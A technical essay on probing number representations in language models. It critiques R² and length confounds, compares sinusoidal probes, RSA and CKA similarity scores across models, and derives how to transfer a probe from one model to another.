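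Zhu, Kadlčík, Štefánik and their colleagues report accuracy or regression error rather than description length. Near-perfect accuracy after training a probe on 95% of the integers shows that the pattern is regular, but not how few integers the probe would need to learn it.

### When a high R² means little

Regression studies often report $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions explain:

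$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}}$$

If the variance is huge, even a large error can be small relative to it. Zhu and colleagues use numbers with two to ten digits, with equally many problems at each length. Each extra digit adds $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ to the average base-2 logarithm, so differences in length contribute a variance of about $3.32^2 \times (9^2-1)/12 \approx 73.6$. An even spread of numbers within each length adds only 0.7, for a total of 74.3.

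A probe with a root-mean-square error of 0.5 on this scale is typically off by a factor of $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$, so it might read 437 as 618 or 309. Its mean squared error is 0.25, which gives $R^2 = 1 - 0.25/74.3 \approx 0.997$. If all the numbers have the same number of digits, the variance is only about 0.7, and the same error gives an $R^2$ of about 0.64.

| Typical error in $\log_2$ | Wrong by a factor of | $R^2$ over 2 to 10 digits | $R^2$ within one length |
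|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (a probe that uses only length) | 1.80 | 0.990 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.997 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.9999 | 0.986 |
| 0.014 | 1.01 | 0.999997 | 0.9997 |

A probe that recovers only a number's length already scores an $R^2$ of at least 0.99, so $R^2$ barely distinguishes it from a probe that recovers the value to within 1%. Zhu and colleagues made the difference visible by also reporting how many predictions fell within 1% of the true value. Calculating $R^2$ separately for each length would also have shown how imprecise the predictions were.

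$R^2$ can also make a probe look worse than it is. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* applied regression probes to numbers in scientific papers and obtained an $R^2$ of only 0.51 on Mistral 7B, with a median error of 19%. A probe that used only a number's length on Zhu and colleagues' data would have an $R^2$ of 0.99 and a median error of about 58%. The two measures rank these probes in opposite orders because a few very large errors lower $R^2$ a lot but hardly affect the median.

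Studies with sinusoidal probes count only exact matches. A wide range of numbers can't inflate this score, but it doesn't measure how close the wrong predictions came. A regression that always missed by one would score zero, although it would have narrowed 1,000 possibilities to two or three.

### Length instead of value

Llama 2 and Mistral could get a number's length from its token count without representing its value. The horizontal bands in Zhu and colleagues' early-layer predictions suggest that their probes detected little more than length in those layers.

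Probes for properties other than numbers have the same problem. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tests whether probes can estimate how many propositions a sentence contains from its embedding. The sentence's token count alone has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference counts, higher than that of two of the three probes. When token count is held constant, the probes still have correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. In comparisons between sentences of exactly equal length, they are right about 67% to 71% of the time. These controls show that the probes found something beyond length, which the raw correlations couldn't show.

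Zhu and colleagues ran a control of this kind. For each addition problem, they drew a random third number with as many digits as the two in the problem, and trained probes to predict it from the hidden states. These probes could use only the length. The probes for the real numbers consistently did better, which is good evidence that the hidden states encode more than length. At positions before the second number appears, probes for that number did no better than the control. This is expected, because the model has seen only the first number, which has the same length.

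The random number in their control changes from problem to problem even when the real numbers are the same, so a probe can't memorise it as it could in one of Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The experiment therefore rules out length as the whole explanation but doesn't test for memorisation.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. A similar control for number probes could shuffle values among numbers of equal length.

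In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues controlled for length directly. They probed eight-digit numbers at each digit for the value read so far, such as 12 after the second digit of 12345678, so all the values at a given position had the same length. As the values grew longer, the correlations stayed stable, but the share of predictions within 1% fell significantly. The researchers concluded that long numbers are harder for models to encode precisely.

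Memorisation may explain part of that decline, because a probe's training data probably includes nearly all the two-digit beginnings, whereas almost every seven-digit beginning is new.

The later studies with sinusoidal probes mostly avoid the length problem, because token count is constant in models with number tokens. The number of digits still varies, but 900 of the 1,000 integers have three digits, so length alone would do little to identify an exact integer.

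### Value or notation

Even a probe that predicts every number exactly may be decoding how the number is written rather than its value. In these experiments, the text "437" always occurs with the value 437, so a probe could predict correctly from either one. To separate the two, researchers need numbers that look different but are close in value, or numbers that look similar but are far apart in value.

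*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* uses questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Regression probes trained on ordinary and scientific notation together predicted the numbers' logarithms with an $R^2$ above 0.998 on Mistral 7B. This accuracy does not establish that the model represents magnitude independently of notation, because probes trained on one notation did poorly on the other. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an $R^2$ of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had 0.34 on ordinary notation. The numbers have two to nine digits, so an $R^2$ of 0.56 corresponds to a typical error of at least a factor of 30, far worse than an estimate based only on the number of digits.

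The mixed probe's success doesn't show that the model has a common code for both notations, because the probe could combine two separate codes. Suppose one direction $u$ tracks the magnitude of ordinary numerals and stays constant for scientific ones, while another direction $v$ does the reverse. Then the single probe $u + v$ works for both, although the model has no common code. The failed transfer also doesn't rule out a shared direction, because many directions fit the training data for one notation equally well, and the probe may have learned one that works only for that notation. The paper gives a similar explanation and calls these models underdetermined.

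Comparing numbers as close as 570 and 580 requires more precision than the regressions have. The base-2 logarithms of these two numbers differ by 0.025, while the median error for Mistral 7B on this dataset is 2.3%, which corresponds to a difference of 0.033. For pairs within about 15% of each other, the researchers found that choosing the larger number from the regression predictions was no better than chance.

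A classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt to pick the larger number did better on close pairs, and much better in four of the seven open models. So these models seem to encode the result of the comparison in addition to the two rough magnitudes. When asked directly, with one worked example in the prompt, they answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, approach the question through similarity. They asked six models to rate how similar two integers are, for every pair from 0 to 999, and compared the ratings with two distances. The edit distance counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one numeral into the other. The numerical distance is, apart from a tiny correction for zero,

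$$d(x,y) = 1 - \exp\left(-\lvert\log x - \log y\rvert\right) = 1 - \frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}$$

The numerals 438 and 537 are each one edit away from 437. Numerically, 438 is at a distance of 0.002 and 537 at 0.19.

On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and both together explained 73%. When numbers in the prompt had the form int(437), a programming notation for integers, the variance explained by edit distance fell to 16%. With str(437), the notation for text, it rose to 31%, while the variance explained by numerical distance fell to 41%. The models' ratings therefore depend on both kinds of similarity, and context changes the influence of each without eliminating either.

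Marjieh and colleagues looked for the same mixture inside Llama 3.1 8B by training two linear probes at the last token of the prompt, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict edit distance.

| Probe's target | Correlation with numerical distance | Correlation with edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Edit distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

They interpret the correlations with the wrong distance as a sign that the two codes are entangled. Part of the correlation could come from the distances themselves, because numbers with similar values often share digits. The separate shares of 61% and 21% add up to more than the combined 73%, which confirms that the distances overlap. The probes were trained on 9,500 random pairs, so each integer occurred in about 19 of them. Nearly all the test pairs were new combinations of numbers that had appeared in training.

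Still, if a probe can recover edit distance, the model must have learned from text which numerals share digits, because each of these integers is one token in Llama 3.1 8B and the model never receives the digits separately. The mixture of spelling and value can also affect answers. In one test, the models had to choose whether 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to a target of 785. On three-digit problems like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the option with the more similar spelling 36.86% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

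Even if a sinusoidal probe decodes ordinary numerals exactly, that doesn't show whether the model encodes remainders or final digits, because in base 10 the two codes give the same predictions. For example, 437 and 537 have the same remainders when divided by 10 and by 100, so waves with those periods put them at the same points. But the two numerals also end in the same two digits.

Changing the base could help distinguish whether a probe reads a number's value or its spelling. Marjieh and colleagues asked three models to rate numbers written in base 4 and base 8. For Llama 3.1 70B, edit distance explained 11% of the variance in ratings in base 10 and 37% in base 4, which suggests that the model relies more on spelling when the notation is unfamiliar. Training a probe on base-10 numerals and testing it on the same values in base 4 would test whether this also holds for hidden states.

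### Probes that miss what is there

Low accuracy can also be misleading. The regressions on number embeddings had suggested that the representations were imprecise, but a sinusoidal probe later recovered nearly every integer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for decoding the hundreds digit of a model's answer to an addition problem. In deeper layers, where the digits lie roughly in a circle, a linear regression did poorly but other probes recovered the digit with high accuracy.

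Llama 3 splits numbers above 999 into three-digit tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tested how much information about the earlier tokens remains in the hidden state at the last one. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news articles chosen to be newer than the models, and compared sinusoidal probes with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for reading hidden states.

TunedLens fits an adjustment for each layer so that an intermediate hidden state gives roughly the same next-token predictions as the finished computation:

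$$U\left(A_l h^l + b_l\right) \approx U h^{L}$$

Here $U$ is the model's own matrix that turns a final hidden state $h^L$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and $A_l$ and $b_l$ make up the fitted adjustment for layer $l$.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the sinusoidal probe recovered the second-to-last token of a number with 99% accuracy. Its accuracy fell quickly in numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. TunedLens could detect ordinary words up to five tokens back, but it could detect number tokens only up to two back, with about 50% accuracy. Someone who used only TunedLens would conclude that the model discards earlier parts of a number faster than earlier words.

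The sinusoidal result refutes that conclusion for nearby pieces, since a probe can only recover information that is present. The comparison is weaker evidence about why TunedLens fails, because Štefánik and colleagues trained their probe to recover earlier number pieces, whereas TunedLens is trained to predict the next token. TunedLens outputs an earlier piece only if the hidden state also makes that piece a likely next token. Training a plain linear classifier on the same earlier pieces would show how much of the gap comes from the sinusoidal form and how much from the training target.

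Even the improved sinusoidal probe can miss information that a model represents. Štefánik and colleagues applied it to the days of the week and the months, training on all items but one and testing on the one left out. In every model, it identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months, missing only the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. The error therefore depends on which item is numbered zero, not on how the models represent Monday. The older sinusoidal probe did worse in most other cases, but it identified all seven days in one of the models, which confirms that the information was there.

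A low score from one probe is hard to interpret without a second probe of a different form. For OLMo 2 32B, even the results of four probes don't show whether the embeddings encode numbers in some other way.

### From templates to ordinary text

A probe can also fail because its training prompts were too uniform. Štefánik and colleagues trained one set of probes on Llama 3.2 1B with arithmetic templates and another with ordinary sentences, then tested each set on both kinds of text. The probes trained on templates worked on templates but failed on ordinary sentences, while those trained on ordinary sentences worked on both.

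A simple model explains why transfer might work in only one direction. Suppose the hidden state is the sum of a part $g(n)$ that depends on the number and a part $c$ that depends on the surrounding text. A feature with weights $w$ then has the value

$$w\cdot h = w\cdot g(n) + w\cdot c$$

In a fixed template, $c$ hardly changes from one prompt to the next, so the probe can learn to compensate for $w\cdot c$ even when it is large. In ordinary text, $c$ changes with every sentence, so a probe trained on such text needs weights that keep $w\cdot c$ small. Those weights will usually work in a template as well.

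*How Much is Left?* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for the number of tokens a model has yet to write. On Mistral 7B, a probe trained on a synthetic task called Countdown had an average error of 21 tokens on that task and 258 on Count, another synthetic task. Probes trained on natural-language datasets also worked on the synthetic ones. The paper attributes this to each synthetic dataset tying the target to a single feature of the prompt. A probe can fit such a dataset using any direction correlated with that feature, whether or not the direction contains information about length on other datasets.

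Given this asymmetry, a template-trained probe's failure on ordinary sentences is poor evidence that the model encodes numbers differently there. Probes trained on ordinary sentences do work on templates, which suggests that the model encodes numbers at least partly the same way in both. The asymmetry also limits how far one can generalise from the many studies that used only arithmetic prompts, including Zhu and colleagues' study.

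But training on real text doesn't guarantee a good probe. The regressions trained and tested on scientific papers reached an $R^2$ of only 0.51. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* suggests that numbers play many roles in papers and that a model may encode them in different directions depending on the role. The sinusoidal probes did much better on recipes, legal dates and medical codes, but those numbers were integers below 1,000, while the numbers from papers were decimals or in scientific notation. No one has tested both kinds of probe on the same numbers from scientific text, so the difference could come from the texts, the numbers or the probes.

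## Measuring how similar number embeddings are across models

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 may arrange their number embeddings differently even if separate probes can recover 437 from both. For example, the embedding of 437 might be closest to that of 438 in one model and to that of 537 in the other. Researchers can compare the arrangements without a probe by checking whether numbers with similar embeddings in one model also have similar embeddings in the other.

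### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, starts with the same items in both models. For each model, one computes the similarity of every pair of items and puts the results in a table. The score is the correlation between the two tables. With cosine similarity, a common choice, the formula is

$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B)=\operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(S^A_{ij},\,S^B_{ij}\right),\qquad S^A_{ij}=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

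where $x_i$ is model A's vector for item $i$, and $S^B$ is the same table for model B. The integers from 0 to 999 form 499,500 pairs.

Suppose model A places numbers on a circle of period 10, model B places them on a circle of period 100, and model C uses both circles, with equal radii and in orthogonal planes. In models A and B, the cosine similarity of two numbers is the cosine of the angle between them. In model C, it is the average of their similarities in A and B.

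| Pair | Model A (period 10) | Model B (period 100) | Model C (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 7 and 12 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| 7 and 17 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 8 and 12 | −0.81 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 8 and 17 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 12 and 17 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.02 |

The correlation between the columns is −0.56 for A and B and 0.998 for A and C. For B and C it is −0.51, even though C contains B's entire circle. The four numbers being compared all lie within ten of each other, so the period-100 circle barely separates them and has little effect on C's table. Over all the integers from 0 to 999, the two circles contribute equally, and C has an RSA of about 0.71 with each of the other models. An RSA score therefore depends on the items as well as the models.

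Rotating all of a model's vectors together or multiplying them by the same constant doesn't change their cosine similarities. The vectors can also have a different number of entries in each model, because the similarity table always has one row per item. RSA can therefore compare models whose axes don't correspond. For the same reason, two models can have an RSA of 1 even though a probe trained on one fails on the other.

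RSA does depend on the relative sizes of the circles. Suppose two models each have dials of periods 10, 100 and 1000, with squared radii $p_T$ in the first model and $q_T$ in the second. Over all 1,000 integers, their score is almost exactly

$$\mathrm{RSA}\approx\frac{\sum_T p_T\,q_T}{\sqrt{\sum_T p_T^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_T q_T^2}}$$

A high RSA score doesn't guarantee that both models encode numbers fully. If the first model has three dials of the same size and the second has only the first two, the score is 0.82, although the second model can't tell 437 from 537. A low score also doesn't mean that either model encodes numbers badly. If the squared radii are 8, 1 and 1 in one model and 1, 1 and 8 in the other, the score is only 0.26, but without noise a linear probe could recover every integer from either model.

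### Eight models from three families

Štefánik and colleagues applied RSA to the input embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. They scored the similarity of every pair of models twice, once on the number tokens and once on 1,000 random word pieces found in every model's vocabulary. The number tokens scored higher in every pair. The researchers concluded that the models converge to embedding spaces with an equivalent similarity structure.

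"Equivalent" is too strong, because Kadlčík and colleagues also report that some models, especially in the Phi family, match the others less well. Three families give only three comparisons between families, and two of those involve Phi. The best evidence that models from different developers agree closely is therefore the match between Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Models from the same family can be expected to agree more, since one developer trained them in similar ways. Phi 4's weaker match doesn't seem to hurt its arithmetic. In their tests, it had error rates of 0.00% in both addition and subtraction, the lowest of any model.

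The random word pieces show that the agreement isn't a general property of these models' embeddings, but they are an easy baseline to beat because they are unrelated to one another, while the integers are ordered. If two models encoded only the rough size of each number, their tables would still be similar, and the agreement would probably still be higher for numbers than for the random pieces. A stricter test would measure how much agreement remains after accounting for magnitude and shared digits, the two kinds of similarity that Marjieh and colleagues separated in models' ratings of number pairs.

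### The 63 strongest frequencies

Štefánik and colleagues also compared the waves in the embeddings. They reduced each model's number embeddings with principal component analysis, arranged them in order of value and applied a Fourier transform, which measures the strength of each frequency. A frequency of $j$ here means $j$ full waves over the 1,000 integers, or a period of $1000/j$. Period 10 is therefore frequency 100. The highest possible frequency is 500, which is period 2, so there are about 500 frequencies to rank.

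For each pair of models, they took the $k$ strongest frequencies in each and computed the intersection over union, which is the number of frequencies in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

where $m$ is the number of shared frequencies. At $k=63$, the score for number tokens was a perfect 1 in every pair of models.

Chance can't explain the perfect agreement, since two random sets of 63 out of 500 frequencies would share only about eight, for a score of about 0.07. But the researchers chose 63 because it is the largest cutoff at which all the models agree perfectly, so the choice guaranteed a perfect score. The finding is that perfect agreement extends to a cutoff as high as 63. Agreement could remain high just above that cutoff, since two models that shared 63 of their top 64 frequencies would still score 0.97.

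At cutoffs above about 250 frequencies, the comparison reverses, and the embeddings of random word pieces are more similar across models than those of numbers. The models therefore share the strong waves in their number embeddings but not the whole spectrum. This would be expected if the weaker frequencies were mostly noise that differs from model to model.

The score is also unaffected by how strong each wave is within the top 63. In the earlier example, one model has squared radii of 8, 1 and 1, and the other has 1, 1 and 8. They share all three frequencies, but their RSA is 0.26. Two models can therefore show spectral convergence, meaning peaks at the same periods, and still have quite different layouts.

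Decimal notation could account for some of the overlap. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last two digits repeats every 100 integers, so apart from a constant, it can contain only the 50 frequencies that are multiples of 10. A pattern that depends only on the hundreds digit contains none of those 50 and is usually strongest at the lowest frequencies. If two models each built the embedding of 437 by adding a vector for "4" in the hundreds place, one for "3" in the tens place and one for "7" in the units place, many of their strongest frequencies would coincide even if their digit vectors were unrelated. The overlap is good evidence that the models share a base-10 structure, but weaker evidence that they share a particular set of circles. Controlled training runs are a better way to find out why the peaks arise.

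### The missing exception and the shared vocabulary

The choice of models matters because OLMo 2 32B is a known exception to the wave pattern. Štefánik and colleagues follow Kadlčík and colleagues in their choice of models, and the earlier study's arithmetic comparison also covered eight models, including OLMo 2 32B. But Štefánik and colleagues list the exclusion of models above 30 billion parameters as a limitation, which would rule out OLMo 2 32B. If so, they found perfect overlap in a set that excludes the model most likely to reduce it.

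Including this model would be informative whatever the outcome. An overlap score uses only the ranking of frequencies, so the model could still have the same top 63 frequencies even if its peaks barely stand out from the rest. The RSA score would probably drop more, because irregularities in the embeddings directly alter the similarities.

The tokenizers of Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 aren't independent either. All three build on the vocabulary that OpenAI made for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they share the same number tokens. The models therefore divide numbers in the same way, although they were trained separately.

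This comparison doesn't extend directly to models such as Mistral and Qwen, which have no input embedding for 437. Including them would require comparing hidden states, which depend on the prompt and the layer. The evidence from input embeddings therefore doesn't show whether models with different tokenizers converge.

### Similarity scores that grow with model size

Most research on convergence concerns images and ordinary text, and it has run into trouble with the similarity scores themselves. Its standard measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with one row per item and one column per vector entry, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

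$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Like RSA, it ignores rotation and uniform scaling. For the example with three dials, it gives the same values as RSA, 0.82 and 0.26.

The two measures can differ greatly on noisy data. The numerator of CKA is a sum over all pairs of items, where each term is the pair's dot product in one model times its dot product in the other. The pairs include each item with itself, and those terms are always positive, so the sum is positive even if the two models have nothing in common. For random vectors with $d$ independent entries and $n$ items, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors with 4,096 entries each would have a CKA of about 0.80. Real embeddings vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers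 the figure, but a raw CKA of 0.8 on 1,000 number tokens would still be hard to interpret on its own.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this inflation grows with the ratio of width to the number of items, so larger models can look more alike just because their vectors have more dimensions. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, and deeper models have more chances for a high score.

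Their remedy is to shuffle the items in one model, so that the vector for one item is paired with the vector for another, and recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of the scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. When researchers report the best match over many layers, they must also use the best match over those layers for each shuffled comparison.

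Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with accompanying text. Before it, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability, a trend that others had taken as support for the Platonic representation hypothesis. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. A measure of local agreement, mutual nearest neighbours, hardly changed and stayed near 0.85. It takes each item's $k$ closest items in both models and computes the average share that they have in common:

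$$\mathrm{mKNN}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N^X_k(i)\cap N^Y_k(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here $N^X_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in the first model, and $N^Y_k(i)$ is the corresponding set in the second. Gröger and colleagues used $k=10$ and concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours as they become more capable, but not on the overall geometry.

Neither source of inflation casts much doubt on the RSA result for numbers. Štefánik and colleagues compared one set of input embeddings per model, so they had no layers to search. Gröger and colleagues expect inflation in geometric measures, and they count RSA as one. But the version defined above leaves each item's similarity to itself out of the table, and its average score over all possible shuffles is exactly zero. A shuffled comparison would still be worth reporting, though it is unlikely to overturn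 the result.

Another difference between the studies is that Gröger and colleagues test whether similarity increases with capability, whereas Štefánik and colleagues test whether it is high. The one known exception to the wave pattern, OLMo 2 32B, is the largest model in its family, which counts against similarity increasing with model size.

### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether local agreement is what models share. It objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared CKA with nearest neighbours. CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, while nearest neighbours are local and record only which items are related, not how far apart they are.

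To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all $n$ items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of the $n-1$ links that the two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score also tended to rise with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

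Next, they gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the models:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log D_X(i,j)-\log D_Y(i,j)\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are distances that have been put on a common scale, and $\tau$ now sets the tolerance. At $\tau=0.1$, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Nearest-neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
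|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues point out. Their more informative result is that the scores' upward trend with model capability also flattens. Image and text models seem to agree increasingly on which items belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

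For numbers, however, agreement on neighbours may be no more robust than agreement on the overall layout. On dials, changing the relative sizes of the circles changes which numbers are neighbours. In the model with squared radii of 8, 1 and 1, the ten numbers closest to 437 all end in 7. In the model with 1, 1 and 8, the ten closest include 436, 438, 435 and 439, and only 427 and 447 appear in both lists. The nearest-neighbour score is therefore 0.2, well above chance (0.01) but slightly below the RSA of 0.26.

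Unlike RSA and the frequency overlap, nearest-neighbour scores for number embeddings would show whether two models both place 437 next to 438, for example, or whether one of them places it next to 537.

### Untrained models can look more alike

Shuffling tests whether two models are more similar than chance, but not whether the similarity comes from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, using the hidden state at the last token of each problem. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights scored 0.864.

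Both CKA scores may be inflated because the hidden states are wide relative to the sample of only 800 problems. But the overlap of each problem's five nearest neighbours also shows that the untrained models share structure. The overlap is 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, against a chance level below 0.01. Untrained models probably share structure because a network with random weights still passes on differences between its inputs, so two problems with many words in common produce similar hidden states in any such network.

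Usama and Chang conclude that much of the observed convergence comes from architecture and that training drives models apart, but their results for individual layers complicate this. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The CKA between trained models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and it reached 0.944 in the middle layers. The average of 0.612 thus combines layers with very different similarity. Showing that training reduces similarity throughout would require comparing trained and untrained models layer by layer.

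Similar hidden states also don't imply similar behaviour. Two models had a higher CKA when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). Models' hidden states were more alike on problems that most models failed than on those that most solved, except in mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which would push successful models towards similar representations. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing.

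This objection doesn't undermine the agreement between number embeddings. Two untrained models have unrelated random embeddings for number tokens, so their RSA would be near zero, and the agreement that Štefánik and colleagues found must come from training. The objection is more serious for hidden states, especially in models that split numbers into digits, and any study of convergence in hidden states would need a comparison with untrained models.

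Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.000 between models at the embedding layer and attribute it to the models' different vocabularies. But with only 800 problems and such wide vectors, even unrelated embeddings would normally score well above zero. The score more likely comes from measuring at the last token of each prompt. If every prompt ends with the same token, its input embedding is identical for every problem, and subtracting the mean leaves only zeros. The result therefore has no bearing on whether different models arrange the embeddings of 0 to 999 in the same way.

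## Applying one model's probe to another model

The direct test of whether a probe trained on one model works on another is to apply it there, since even a perfect RSA score doesn't show that it will. There is no reason to expect a probe to work if it is copied without conversion. After conversion with an alignment map, probes for properties such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review keep most of their accuracy. No one seems to have published such a test for numeric values, so there is no direct evidence yet that number probes are universal in the strong sense.

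### A circle turned by 72 degrees

Researchers must convert a probe before applying it to another model. The two models' hidden states often differ in length, and even when the lengths match, their axes are unrelated because the models were trained separately from random weights. The layers of a single model share their axes, so the cross-layer probes of Štefánik and colleagues needed no conversion.

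Take two toy models whose vectors have only two entries. Both place the digits 0 to 9 on a circle of radius 1, a clean version of the dials that Levy and Geva fitted to real hidden states. Model A puts the digit $k$ at $36k$ degrees. Model B uses the same circle turned by 72°, so its digit $k$ is at $36k + 72$ degrees. A linear probe trained on A has the label weights

$$w_k = (\cos 36k^\circ,\ \sin 36k^\circ)$$

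and picks the mark closest to the vector. In B, the digit 7 lies at 324°, where A has its 9. The copied probe therefore gives the label 9 a score of 1 and the label 7 a score of only 0.31.

| Digit in the text | Angle in A | Angle in B | Copied probe reads | After turning B back by 72° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 72° | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 108° | 180° | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 252° | 324° | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 288° | 0° | 0 | 8 |
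| 9 | 324° | 36° | 1 | 9 |

The copied probe's output is two too high for every digit, with 8 and 9 wrapping round to 0 and 1. Its accuracy is 0%, worse than guessing, even though the RSA between the models is perfect and a new probe trained on B would make no mistakes. If B's digits instead went round the circle in the opposite direction from A's, starting from the same place, the copied probe would get only 0 and 5 right.

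Real models show the same contrast. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) gave translations of the same sentences to small language models with identical architectures, each trained on only one of nine languages. For each sentence's vector in one model, they found the most similar vector in the other. It belonged to the translation 0.2% of the time before they fitted a single rotation for the pair of models, and 88.7% afterward. The CKA was 0.713 before and after, because rotation can't change it.

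### The transfer rule

Suppose a map predicts A's hidden state from B's hidden state on the same text:

$$h_A \approx M h_B + b$$

The matrix $M$ has a row for each entry of A's vector and a column for each entry of B's, so the two widths can differ. A's probe computes $w_A \cdot h_A + c$. Substituting the map gives

$$w_A\cdot h_A + c \;\approx\; w_A\cdot(Mh_B+b)+c \;=\; (M^{\top}w_A)\cdot h_B + (w_A\cdot b + c)$$

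The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for B, with weights $M^{\top}w_A$ and a new constant. No one has to label any data for B. In the toy example, $M$ turns B's vectors back by 72°, so $M^{\top}$ turns the probe's weights forward by 72°. The weights for the label 7 move to 324°, the angle at which B represents 7.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive the same rule but ignore the constant. They can do so because they only measure whether a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. A number probe needs its constant. In a regression on base-2 logarithms, like that of Zhu and colleagues, a constant that is too high by 1 would double every predicted number. A classifier over integers has a separate constant $w_k\cdot b$ for each label, and leaving these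 out can change which label it predicts.

For a sinusoidal probe, the rule affects only the features that the probe extracts from the hidden state:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}h_A \approx (W_{\text{in}}M)\,h_B + W_{\text{in}}b$$

A sinusoidal probe trained on model A keeps the same frequencies, phases and amplitudes when applied to model B, so the transfer tests whether those values also work for B.

Moving a probe from model A to model B uses a map from B's vectors to A's. Fitting a map from A to B and applying it to the probe's weights gives the same result only when the map is a pure rotation. If B's vectors are ten times as long as A's along one axis, the probe's weight on that axis has to become ten times smaller to produce the same score, but the map from A to B makes it ten times larger. Sadeghi and Becker tested this wrong rule as a control. For probes moved to Gemma 3 12B, it retained between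 −10% and 17% of the advantage over chance that Gemma's own probes had, while the correct rule retained 86% to 91%.

No real map is exact. If $e$ is the map's error in reconstructing $h_A$, the transferred score is off by $w_A\cdot e$, so only errors along the probe's weights matter. A map can therefore miss most of the variation in A's hidden states and still transfer a probe well. It can also capture 99% of the variation and fail to transfer a number probe, if the number circles lie in the remaining 1%. A map's overall quality is a poor guide to whether a given probe will transfer.

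### Fitting the map

Sadeghi and Becker fit $M$ and $b$ by ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$\min_{M,b}\ \sum_x \lVert h_A(x)-Mh_B(x)-b\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

The sum runs over 12,800 texts $x$ from Wikipedia, and another 3,200 texts are used to choose $\alpha$. The penalty is needed because a map between two vectors of 4,096 entries has almost 17 million weights. But the penalty also shrinks the map most along directions in which B's states vary little, and these may include the directions of the number circles if the texts contain few numbers. In the earlier example with the number 437, halving the features for period 10 would cut the lead of 437 over 436 from 0.12 to 0.06, so less noise could make the probe give the wrong answer.

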